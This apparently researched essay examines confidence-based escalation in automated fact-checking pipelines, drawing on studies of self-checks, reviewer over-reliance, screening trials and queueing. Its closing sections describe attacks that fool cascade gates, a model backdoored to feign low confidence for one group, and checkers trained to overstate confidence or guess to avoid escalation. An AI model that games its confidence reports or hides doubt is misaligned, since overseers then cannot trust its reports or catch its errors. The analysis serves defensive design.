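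A second look may catch a slip in reasoning but miss a falsehood that the model has learned. This is only the study's interpretation, but it would be a problem for fact-checking, since many false claims that spread are popular misconceptions. The models were also small and weak by 2026 standards. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model got only 28% of the science questions right, barely better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to check anything with.

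TinyLlama's 0.36 means that its self-check tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A publisher could reverse the ranking and get 0.64, but reversing it on the science questions would give a score slightly worse than guessing, so this helps only if someone knows in advance which kind of question is coming.

A method can also reduce errors by picking more right answers to begin with. At 80% coverage on science questions, Qwen 7B's error rate was 27.1% with the self-check and 23.5% with summed likelihood, although the self-check ranked answers better. The self-check ranked answers picked by average likelihood, 40% of which were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have left an error rate of about 25%. Summed likelihood did better than that, so it must have picked more right answers.

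### Confident verdicts on conflicting evidence

The face-mask claim was one of 150 in Xu's test that AVeriTeC labels as having conflicting evidence. The panel of three models called 28 of them (18.7%) supported or refuted. Four newer models working alone did so for 21% to 48%. Xu's instructions encouraged the models to answer "conflicting evidence" by listing when to use it and giving three worked examples. With neutral instructions, the newer models called 59% to 64% of these claims supported or refuted.

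The panel's confidence averaged 90% on the 28 errors and 93% on its 78 correct verdicts of "supported" or "refuted." Xu concludes that no threshold in the tested range usefully separates the two groups. The reported rates give a more detailed picture of what happened when the panel needed at least 90% confidence to pick a side:

| Verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" | No threshold | 90% threshold |
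|---|---|---|
| Right | 78 | 65 |
| Wrong, evidence conflicted | 28 | 16 |
| Wrong for another reason | 7 | 1 |

The threshold withheld 31 verdicts, 18 of them wrong, so it would be well worth using if each error costs $400. But it caught only 12 of the 28 errors on claims with conflicting evidence, compared with six of the seven other errors. As a result, 16 of the 17 errors it missed involved conflicting evidence, as the mask verdict did. An ordinary set of claims would produce fewer such errors, since only 38 of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set have conflicting evidence.

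Token probabilities were even less useful. In one run of 279 verdicts, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 99.998%, even on 57 claims where the model wrongly picked a side. The model had written its reasoning first, so the verdict only restated the conclusion of that reasoning.

Asking directly about the evidence worked better. Xu gave each newer model the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether the evidence contained both real support and real refutation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had picked a side, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed Xu's validity test because they often missed conflicts they had reported in their own verdicts. With a suitable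 model, one extra call could flag about two-thirds of these errors, but roughly one in ten correct verdicts would also be rechecked.

### Repeating and rewording the question

Checking whether repeated answers agree doesn't require the model to state a sensible confidence number, but it finds errors only if the wrong answers vary. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 86% of the groups.

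Some drop is inevitable with 16 chances to fail. But a model that was right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions, and a model that fails such a question once is likely to fail it again. The published scores show how often:

| Model | Wrong on one try | Wrong on all four tries | Mixed results in four tries | Share of errors where all four tries failed |
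|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% | about 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 68% |

Mixed results always reveal a problem, and they are rare enough that escalating them takes little extra work. But this would catch only about one in 20 of the best model's errors, and about a third to two-fifths of the other models'. Repetition could catch more if the four wrong answers differed, but these scores don't record whether they did.

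Rewording the claim looks more promising. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four variants, it failed on just one of them 61% to 85% of the time. A fact-checker could test the claim "wages rose faster than prices" alongside "prices rose more slowly than wages," which should get the same verdict, and "prices rose faster than wages," which should get a different one. A second model might help less, because different models often failed on the same variant, as 15 of the 18 did in one group.

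These results are only a rough guide to fact-checking. The variants sometimes changed the correct answer, so they weren't pure rewordings. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already failed. Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers.

### Why models guess

Developers may be training models to hide doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know," so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know."

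Xu observes that this incentive would also discourage a verdict of "not enough evidence." The panel picked a side on six of the 35 claims with that label, about as often as it did on claims with conflicting evidence, but Xu didn't test the cause. The argument is mainly a reason not to rely on a model to express uncertainty unprompted, because a model can guess in its answer and still assign a low probability to "True" when asked to check it.

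Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each test question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a 75% target the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

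Stating such a rule in the prompt doesn't reliably make models follow it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 75% target, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models hardly responded to the target even when the prompt stated the probability that the answer was right.

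Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered. The prompt's wording also matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on under 5% of questions until the target reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well.

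Other researchers have changed how models are trained. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately as well as for answering correctly. The models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave fewer wrong answers as the confidence target rose, and none at 100%, though a model that always abstained would also give none. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty produces only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it trains a model to follow whatever target it is given. For answers based on retrieved documents, *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a confidence penalty with a reward for abstaining, and removing either reduced average precision.

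Such training may not carry over to new targets. When Moon trained a model on two targets, it didn't respond consistently to others. It is safer to ask the model for a verdict and a score, then have the pipeline apply the threshold. Raising the threshold then cannot increase the number of accepted verdicts.

### Uneven groups and changing claims

A signal that works on average can fail for a minority of claims. Suppose a checker handles 900 claims about American politics and 100 about Kenyan politics (the numbers are invented):

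| Claims | Error rate with no threshold | Accepted above threshold | Wrong among accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 American | 10% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 100 Kenyan | 30% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| All 1,000 | 12% | 860 | 64 | 7.4% |

The threshold improves the overall figure, but it makes accepted verdicts on Kenyan politics less reliable and widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 35. This can happen when a checker relies on a shortcut that works for most claims, such as trusting a familiar style of source, and is confidently wrong where the shortcut fails.

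In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. Across five image and text datasets, abstaining on low-confidence cases could widen accuracy gaps between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worse-off group. Abstention helped every group when the researchers first trained models to be about equally accurate on all of them. The study of group error limits described earlier found a similar problem in language models.

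Thresholds can also stop working when the kind of claim changes. Moon recalibrated models' self-checks on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, spread evenly from well-known to obscure subjects. At a 75% target, the transferred threshold scored worse than just giving the models the option to abstain.

A searching agent's stated confidence can mean different things at different steps of the same check. Lin and colleagues tested agents over as many as 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Combining results from all the steps also hid overconfidence in the later ones.

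### Testing a pipeline on its own claims

A publisher can settle the question for its own pipeline by measuring error rates at different levels of confidence on recent claims. It should draw verdicts at random from each confidence band and have someone recheck them without seeing the score. With errors at $400 each and a 15% threshold, three possible results (all invented) would call for different responses:

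| Wrong at 95% confidence or more | Wrong at 85% to 95% | Wrong below 85% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 28% | Escalate below 85% |
| 12% | 30% | 45% | Escalate below 95% |
| 20% | 19% | 21% | Ignore the scores |

In the second row, the checker is overconfident but ranks its verdicts well. In the third, the scores contain almost no information, so the publisher should send everything to people or, if it can't afford that, choose claims by harm or at random.

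A hundred rechecks per band would distinguish the first row from the third. If 3 of 100 verdicts in the most confident band were wrong, and 28 of 100 in the least confident, the 95% intervals would be about 1% to 9% and 20% to 38%. At $40 each, 300 rechecks would cost $12,000. Finding a weak group, such as claims in one language or claims with evidence on both sides, would take a separate sample from that group. The publisher should repeat the test when it changes its model or starts covering a new subject.

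Even with the figures in the first row, the gate would accept many wrong verdicts. If 8,000 of 10,000 verdicts fell in the top band and 1,000 in each of the other two, the gate would escalate 280 wrong verdicts and accept 330. Most of those 330 would be in the top band, where reviewers would have to check about 33 verdicts to find each error.

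## Is the costlier check better, and does it have room?

Escalating a wrong verdict helps only if the next checker gets the claim right and reaches it in time. Every tiered design assumes both. The break-even condition requires the next checker to do better than the current one on the claims it receives, which are usually the hard ones. People tend to assume it will when the next checker is a bigger model or a professional.

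### A bigger model that got fewer claims right

Pavlíček and colleagues compared several ways of using more computation to check a claim. One was to use a larger model, but their 27-billion-parameter model did worse than a 9-billion-parameter one from the same family. Another was to run the smaller model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and take the majority verdict. They also built a procedure called a Tribunal, in which two model roles quote passages for and against the claim and a program checks that the quotations appear in the evidence. An auditor model then reads each quotation without being told what it is supposed to show. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that remain, or abstains if there are none.

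All the methods saw the same evidence for the same 300 claims. A definite verdict here means anything except "not enough evidence."

| Method | Right, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Right when definite | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
| Large model | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| Small model, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |
| Tribunal of small models | 164 | 166 | 78% | 111 |

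The large model did worse because it answered "not enough evidence" on 151 claims, against 93 for the small one. Its definite verdicts were right slightly more often than the small model's, but that difference could easily be chance. One claim was that two named men threw bacon at a mosque and got eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but left out the names. The small model accepted this as support, but the large one didn't. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the large model arguably followed its instructions more closely than the dataset's labellers did.

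The large model's caution helped when the relevant evidence was removed and only unrelated passages were left. It still gave definite verdicts on 21 of the 300 claims, but the small model did so on 43. The large model might therefore be a reasonable choice for a pipeline whose searches often fail.

The finding comes from four open models of roughly 10 to 33 billion parameters, all compressed to run on one machine and tested with their reasoning mode off. The researchers also developed their prompts on the smallest model. The finding is therefore little evidence about the leading commercial models, which are far stronger. Still, publishers should test a larger model on their own claims before making it the second tier.

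The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the small model alone had been right on 63 of them. The Tribunal did better as a second opinion, with the small model's verdict kept whenever the Tribunal abstained. This gave 195 right answers. It corrected 16 of the small model's verdicts and made seven correct ones wrong. The vote of five did just as well with slightly fewer tokens. Both gains are about three percentage points, while reordering the passages changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of claims.

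An earlier test by the same team comes closer to real escalation because it singled out 28 claims on which fewer than six of eight repeated verdicts agreed. A gate based on doubt would escalate exactly these claims. The Tribunal corrected five of the single model's verdicts on them and changed seven correct ones to incorrect. The sample is too small to show harm, but it showed no sign of benefit from the Tribunal, which took about 12 model calls per claim.

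Choosing a second model from another company may not help either. The large model and a similarly sized model from a different family were both wrong on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The small and large models from the same family shared fewer mistakes.

### Do professionals agree with each other?

If the top tier is a person, two good fact-checkers should reach the same verdict on the same claim. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the source of the 6.5% overlap mentioned earlier, compared Snopes and PolitiFact. The two gave identical ratings to 521 (69.6%) of the 749 claims that both had checked.

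The researchers read the other 228 pairs by hand. They attributed 98 to differences in the rating scales, since Snopes has labels such as "scam" and "satire" that PolitiFact lacks. In 59, the organizations had emphasized different things. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise "false," while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the budgets for their offices had gone up. Another 57 pairs contained different claims, such as claims about how many people died in the January 6 riot. Of the remaining 14, 13 differed because of timing and one was a real contradiction.

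One contradiction in 749 claims is very few. If each organization had independently been wrong on 5% of them, the two would have contradicted each other on about 70. So either mistakes were very rare or both organizations made the same ones, which is possible if they relied on the same sources. The researchers worked out their explanations after seeing the disagreements, so those explanations may also be a little generous.

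Claims that two organizations both choose to check are probably clearer than the ones a pipeline would escalate. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker, which found that the two agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in between. The *DeepFact* experts' mistakes on hard claims also suggest that human checking is less reliable when claims are less clear.

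The 69.6% figure is also a useful benchmark for models. A model that matched PolitiFact's exact rating on 70% of these claims would agree with PolitiFact about as often as Snopes does. Some of the model's apparent errors in such a test would be reasonable alternative labels for the same facts.

### When the machine is the better checker

On some tasks, the human tier is now weaker than the automated one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through six written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, by now a very old model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

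Sending these cases from the model to a physician would probably have lowered accuracy. Hospitals would send a hard case to a specialist, though, and the trial was so small that the model's lead over the unaided physicians could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points. Even so, access to a better checker made little difference to the physicians' scores, and the trial didn't establish why.

Answer keys written by human experts can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations, at an average of under $3 each. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who wrote those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, the model's answer was correct.

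Rechecking only the disagreements between an expert and a model would still miss the mistakes they share. Even so, asking the expert to look again was better than automatically keeping the human answer. The *DeepFact* experts likewise did much better when ruling on disputes than when working alone. If a reviewer overturns a strong model's verdict, it is probably worth having a second person read both arguments before publication.

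People keep one clear advantage in fact-checking because they can seek out missing information, for example by phoning a ministry or asking for unpublished figures. Physics problems and written medical cases don't test this ability, since they contain what's needed to solve them.

### Reviewers who follow a wrong verdict

A reviewer who sees the model's verdict is no longer an independent check. Suppose a model escalates 100 claims and its verdicts are right on 60 of them, while a reviewer working alone would be right on 80. If each error costs $400 and each review costs $40, the reviews save $8,000 and cost $4,000. But if the reviewer accepts the model's verdict on half the claims, the expected number right falls to 70, and the reviews only break even.

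Sánchez describes an experiment in which the effect was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, and the researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Sánchez points out that a real screening system makes errors far less often than 30% of the time. But that rate isn't unusual among escalated claims, because a gate is meant to escalate the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

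An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead the person checking. In a small study of ten British screening readers, median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A reviewer who relies on a model to mark suspicious sentences in an article could likewise miss an error in an unmarked sentence.

Reviewers don't always do this badly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing court rulings against defendants who never responded. The reviewers accepted some of the AI assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and its advice helped them overall. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement, so following it was usually sensible. That doesn't mean it is sensible to follow a model on the claims it is least sure of.

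Two studies looked at exactly those cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged claims on which a fact-checking model had a confidence of 62% or less. The researchers varied how much of the model's work the raters saw:

| Rater's accuracy when | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working without the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Seeing the assistant's evidence but no verdict | 79.3% | 64.0% |

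Showing only the evidence helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. No other form of help did both. Some forms helped more when the model was right, but did so much harm when it was wrong that overall accuracy was no higher than without them.

By these figures, unaided raters are more accurate than the model if it is right on fewer than about 68% of the escalated claims. For raters who see the evidence, the threshold is about 76%, so showing them the evidence makes human review worthwhile for more claims.

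*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) instead showed people the model's two likeliest answers on 122 low-confidence items. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The study calls this over-reliance because people adopted the wrong answer more than half the time on these items. But they did no worse on them than people without help, so the result is weak evidence that the display did harm.

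*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides the remedies into those that get reviewers to weigh the evidence themselves and those that explain the system's reasoning or state how sure it is. The first kind looks safer. According to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people over-rely less when they must decide before seeing the machine's answer. Explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only where checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which readers shown a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers shown nothing, while retrieved passages were safer.

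Training and tools are less reliable. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when researchers planted errors in a model's advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse without the course. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), over-reliance on a chatbot persisted even though 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while questioning it. Some of them checked its answers by asking the same chatbot.

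The easiest precaution in a verification pipeline is to give reviewers the claim and the evidence, and reveal the model's verdict only after they have recorded their own. Disagreements can then get the kind of second look that helped the physicists.

### One reader or two

A whole tiered system is harder to test than any of its parts. The best evidence probably comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

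The score estimates how likely cancer is, not how uncertain the AI is. Since the usual verdict in screening is "no cancer," a high score roughly means a high chance that the usual verdict would be wrong, which is what the cost rule requires.

About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That implies about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% less work, and the trial measured a reduction of 44%. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed between screening rounds.

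| Outcome | AI-assigned readers | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the second row as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the true figure could be from 35% fewer to 18% more. It does show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, the margin the researchers had set in advance. The improvement in sensitivity is better supported. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths, or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

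So a tiered system found more cancers with little more than half the reading. How much the tiers contributed is unclear, because the AI also marked suspicious areas and no group in the trial had both the marks and two readers for every scan. MASAI also never used the AI's verdict alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a separate study in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists.

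Claims differ from scans in ways that make such a result harder to repeat. Radiologists look for the same thing in every mammogram, and the evidence is in the image, so they can check a mark by looking at it. Checking a verdict on a claim can mean redoing the research. Cancers that a reader misses also tend to show up within a couple of years, which gives the trial an independent measure of error, whereas a wrong fact-check may never be discovered. People can also adapt their claims to the scoring software, which tumors don't do.

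A second Swedish trial is a better analogy for claims that stay unsettled after a first check. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes how researchers used an AI score to pick 1,315 women whose mammograms had looked clear, then offered an MRI scan to one group and not the other. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had a cancer that screening caught late or missed, against 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly three women against 17. All the women in the trial had high AI scores, so it can't show how much the AI's selection added. But MRI can reveal cancers that a mammogram doesn't show, and a search or a phone call can similarly turn up evidence about a claim that another model wouldn't find by reading the same passages.

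England began a larger trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026, which is planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Why a nearly full queue is so slow

Even an excellent reviewer is of little use to a claim that waits two weeks. Suppose one reviewer takes an hour per claim on average, and claims arrive at random. In the simplest textbook queue, where the length of each check also varies at random, the average time from arrival to finished check is

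time per check ÷ (1 − load),

where load is the share of the reviewer's working hours that incoming claims take up. At 50% load this is two hours, and at 95% it is 20.

This happens because a reviewer can't save up idle hours for a busy day. Say ten extra claims arrive at once, each taking an hour to check. At 50% load, half of each hour is spare, so the reviewer clears the backlog in about 20 hours. At 95% load, only three minutes of each hour are spare, so the same backlog takes 200 hours, during which another burst will probably arrive. Above 100%, the queue keeps growing.

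Each claim that joins the queue also delays others. The total delay it adds, including its own, is the time per check divided by (1 − load)². If an hour's delay to one claim costs $1 (an invented figure), the cost rule can include this delay in dollars. The table assumes that the reviewer is never wrong, a review costs $40 and an error costs $400.

| Load | Average time to a finished check | Total delay added by one more claim | Escalate if chance of error is above |
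|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 4 hours | 11% |
| 80% | 5 hours | 25 hours | 16% |
| 90% | 10 hours | 100 hours | 35% |
| 95% | 20 hours | 400 hours | never |

With no delay costs, the threshold would be 10%. At 95% load, escalating one more claim costs $440, which is more than the error it might prevent would cost. A pipeline that followed this rule wouldn't stay at 95%, because raising the threshold sends fewer claims to the reviewer and lowers the load. A publisher that insists on checking everything can't lower its load this way, so it has to hire people or accept the delay.

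Corrections tend to work less well when they come long after people have seen the false claim, according to reviews of past research cited by Lee and colleagues. But the harm from each hour of delay will differ a lot between claims. False polling hours do all their damage in a day, while a misleading statistic may circulate for years.

Saketos and colleagues go further and adjust the threshold whenever the backlog changes. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finish a question in about one round in three. Without queues, a question should go to an expert if the model's answer has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Including the expected wait raises that threshold to about 31% when no other questions are waiting. It rises further as the queue fills, and when all eight places are taken, the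 system must accept the model's answer whatever the risk.

Faster experts lower the threshold for escalating a claim, because each claim delays the others less. Ignoring the queue made no difference when the experts could finish a question before the next one arrived, but it made results much worse when they were slower.

Limited room for review also makes bad confidence scores more damaging, because each review used on a correct answer is unavailable for a wrong one. On a set of medical exam questions, how often a model agreed with itself barely predicted whether it was right. Even the better of two models was correct on only 79% of its unanimous answers. Measured against the ideal policy, a policy that treated the agreement score as the model's accuracy lost 20 to 65 times as much as one that learned the true accuracies from expert reviews. None of these results account for the mistakes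 people may make when they rush to clear a long queue.

A publisher can also limit submissions instead of choosing which claims to escalate. A cap on how many claims each person may submit is simple and needs no confidence score, but it doesn't limit the total, because more people can submit. It also treats a frequent contributor's important claim the same as a trivial one.

A slightly higher total hardly matters to reviewers with time to spare. In the simple queue above, though, 4% more claims would raise a reviewer's load from 95% to nearly 99% and the average wait for a finished check from 20 hours to more than 80.

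## Can escalation thresholds be gamed?

People have reasons to game a threshold that decides which claims get a closer look. Someone spreading a false claim wants it to get only a quick check. Someone trying to exhaust the fact-checkers wants every claim to get a deep check. The pipeline's operator pays for each deep check and may want fewer of them, or may want a respectable excuse for turning certain people away. A defense against one kind of gaming can make another easier.

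### Staying just under the line

The clearest measurements of gaming come from tax enforcement. Spain's tax authority has two tiers of scrutiny, separated by a public threshold. Since 1995, a special unit has monitored firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below the threshold pay the same taxes, file the same forms and go through the same automatic cross-checks, but the special unit has more auditors per firm, and more experienced ones, to follow up on what the software flags.

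Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied 285,570 firms that reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million. They estimated how many firms would report each level of revenue if there were no threshold at €6 million, then compared that with the actual numbers. More firms than estimated reported slightly less than €6 million, and fewer reported slightly more. Firms near the threshold lowered their reported revenue by about €94,000 (1.6%) on average, counting the many that didn't react. Those that did react lowered it by an average of between €276,000 and €520,000.

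Firms actually selling less can't fully explain the bunching, because the shares of revenue they reported spending on materials and on wages shifted in opposite directions at the threshold. Bunching was also stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers, whose sales leave a paper trail, than among shops and restaurants. Extra auditors are a threat mainly where they have records to examine. By analogy, people may try hardest to avoid a deep check when documents could refute their claim.

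A confidence threshold is usually harder to game than a revenue threshold. A firm knows its own revenue and the exact threshold, and has all year to adjust the figure, while someone making a false claim usually can't see a checker's confidence score. Thresholds based on reach are easier to game. If a newsroom looks only at posts with more than 100,000 views, a rumor spread across ten accounts can get 900,000 views without any one post crossing the threshold. The newsroom can respond by matching the posts and adding up their views.

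Checking one item more closely may also just move evasion to another. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite research from Ecuador, where firms whose revenue was monitored more closely shifted their evasion to items that were harder to verify, such as costs.

### Flooding the expensive tier or switching off the gate

Outside attackers can make a system escalate too much or too little. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two-model cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. In most settings, manipulated inputs made the cheap model pass nearly every question to the expensive one, even when the gate was set to pass on only a tenth of ordinary questions. This raised the operator's costs but improved the answers, because the better model was now giving them. In one test, accuracy rose from 74% to 90%.

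The budget runs out sooner when people staff the expensive tier. If a gate escalates 100 of 1,000 claims and each human review costs $40, the reviews cost $4,000. An attacker who gets nearly all 1,000 claims escalated could raise that to nearly $40,000, if the publisher can find enough reviewers.

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades that handle text. Their attacks on efficiency raised token use by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. Other attacks cut accuracy by up to 84.6% of its original level. These are the worst results, from attackers who had full knowledge of the system.

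They also tested cascades of commercial models without access to the models' internals. Accuracy fell from 91–94% to 74–76% on manipulated inputs. The expensive model alone still got 87–89% of these inputs right, so most of the loss came from the gate failing to escalate cases it should have. Running costs also fell by 15–45%, so an operator who monitored only costs would have thought the system was becoming more efficient.

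Human fact-checkers have faced a cruder version of this problem. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, published in June 2024, describes a pro-Russian campaign that sent emails and social media messages to more than 800 organizations, asking them to verify fabricated videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti. The apparent aim was to waste journalists' time or have them publicize the fakes by debunking them. In a later report, CheckFirst counted over 700 targeted emails and nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024.

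How much time the campaign wasted is less clear. The title of SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, written by fact-checkers in south-east Europe, describes it as still active but "No Longer Overloading." Recipients can save time by sharing the work. If 800 newsrooms each spend an hour checking the same fake video, they use 800 hours in total, but if one publishes its check, the others can match the video to it in a few minutes each. More than 20 fact-checking organizations gave CheckFirst the material they had received.

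If a full queue forces the pipeline to accept the model's answer, as in Saketos and colleagues' system, someone could also flood the queue with junk to get a different false claim through. A safer rule is to hold the verdict, or publish the claim as "not yet checked," until a reviewer is free. Flooding would then delay verdicts but wouldn't get false claims approved.

### When the operator moves the line

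An honest operator can still set a bad threshold. The first section's threshold of a 15% chance of error assumes that a wrong verdict costs $400, but readers may bear most of that cost. If the publisher loses only $100 per error, the threshold based on its own costs is 45%. It would then accept a verdict with a 40% chance of being wrong, and would save money by doing so.

An operator can also raise its advertised accuracy by answering fewer claims. In the earlier example of 10,000 verdicts, 93.9% were right. If the operator declines the fifth it is least confident about and reports accuracy only on the rest, it can advertise 97%. That figure is true, but 2,000 claims would go unanswered. Publishing the share of claims answered alongside accuracy would reveal this, as would reporting what happened to the declined claims.

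A worse abuse is to use "uncertain" as a pretext for discrimination. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a certain group without openly rejecting its members. The lender labels them uncertain and sends them into a review so burdensome that many give up. The researchers showed that the necessary model is easy to make. Using real credit data, they trained a model to report low confidence for people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. Its accuracy for that group was 93.6% before this training and 93.7% afterward, so an audit that measured only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

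A platform could game an escalation threshold to avoid ruling on claims about a large advertiser. Its model would reach the right verdict each time but report low confidence, which would send the claim to a queue that nobody was working through. Random audits of accepted verdicts would miss this, so auditors should also sample claims that the pipeline declined to decide.

### Models that learn to sound sure

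If developers train a checker inside a pipeline, it may learn to overstate its confidence to avoid escalation. Suppose the pipeline accepts verdicts reported with at least 85% confidence and sends the rest to a person. Training gives one point for each accepted verdict that is right and nothing otherwise. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets no points if it reports 60%, but averages 0.6 points if it reports 90%. Training will therefore favor the higher number, even if the developers didn't intend to reward exaggeration.

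Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers, described earlier, would remove the reward for bluffing. At an 85% threshold, the penalty would be about 5.7 points for each accepted error.

The same thing can happen without training, because an operator who tries ten models and keeps the one that escalates the fewest claims will tend to pick an overconfident one. All of this is an argument from incentives, not a measured result, but it is still a good reason to choose models by their results on labelled claims and never by escalation rate alone.

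### Hiding the threshold, or making it random

Keeping the gate's details secret didn't stop Liu and colleagues' attacks on cascades, which worked without knowledge of the threshold or even of which confidence signal the gate used. Secrecy also does little against repeated attempts. If a gate stops a false claim nine times in ten and judges each rewording independently, at least one of 20 rewordings will get through 88% of the time. Language models make rewording easy. A pipeline can reduce this risk by matching new versions to the old claim and applying the earlier decision.

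Fact-checkers who keep their criteria secret also lose the accountability that comes from publishing them. When a politician complains of bias, outsiders can't tell whether the complaint is unfounded or the editor really is biased. A reasonable compromise is to publish the factors, such as harm, reach and doubt, but keep the exact thresholds private and let an outside auditor see them.

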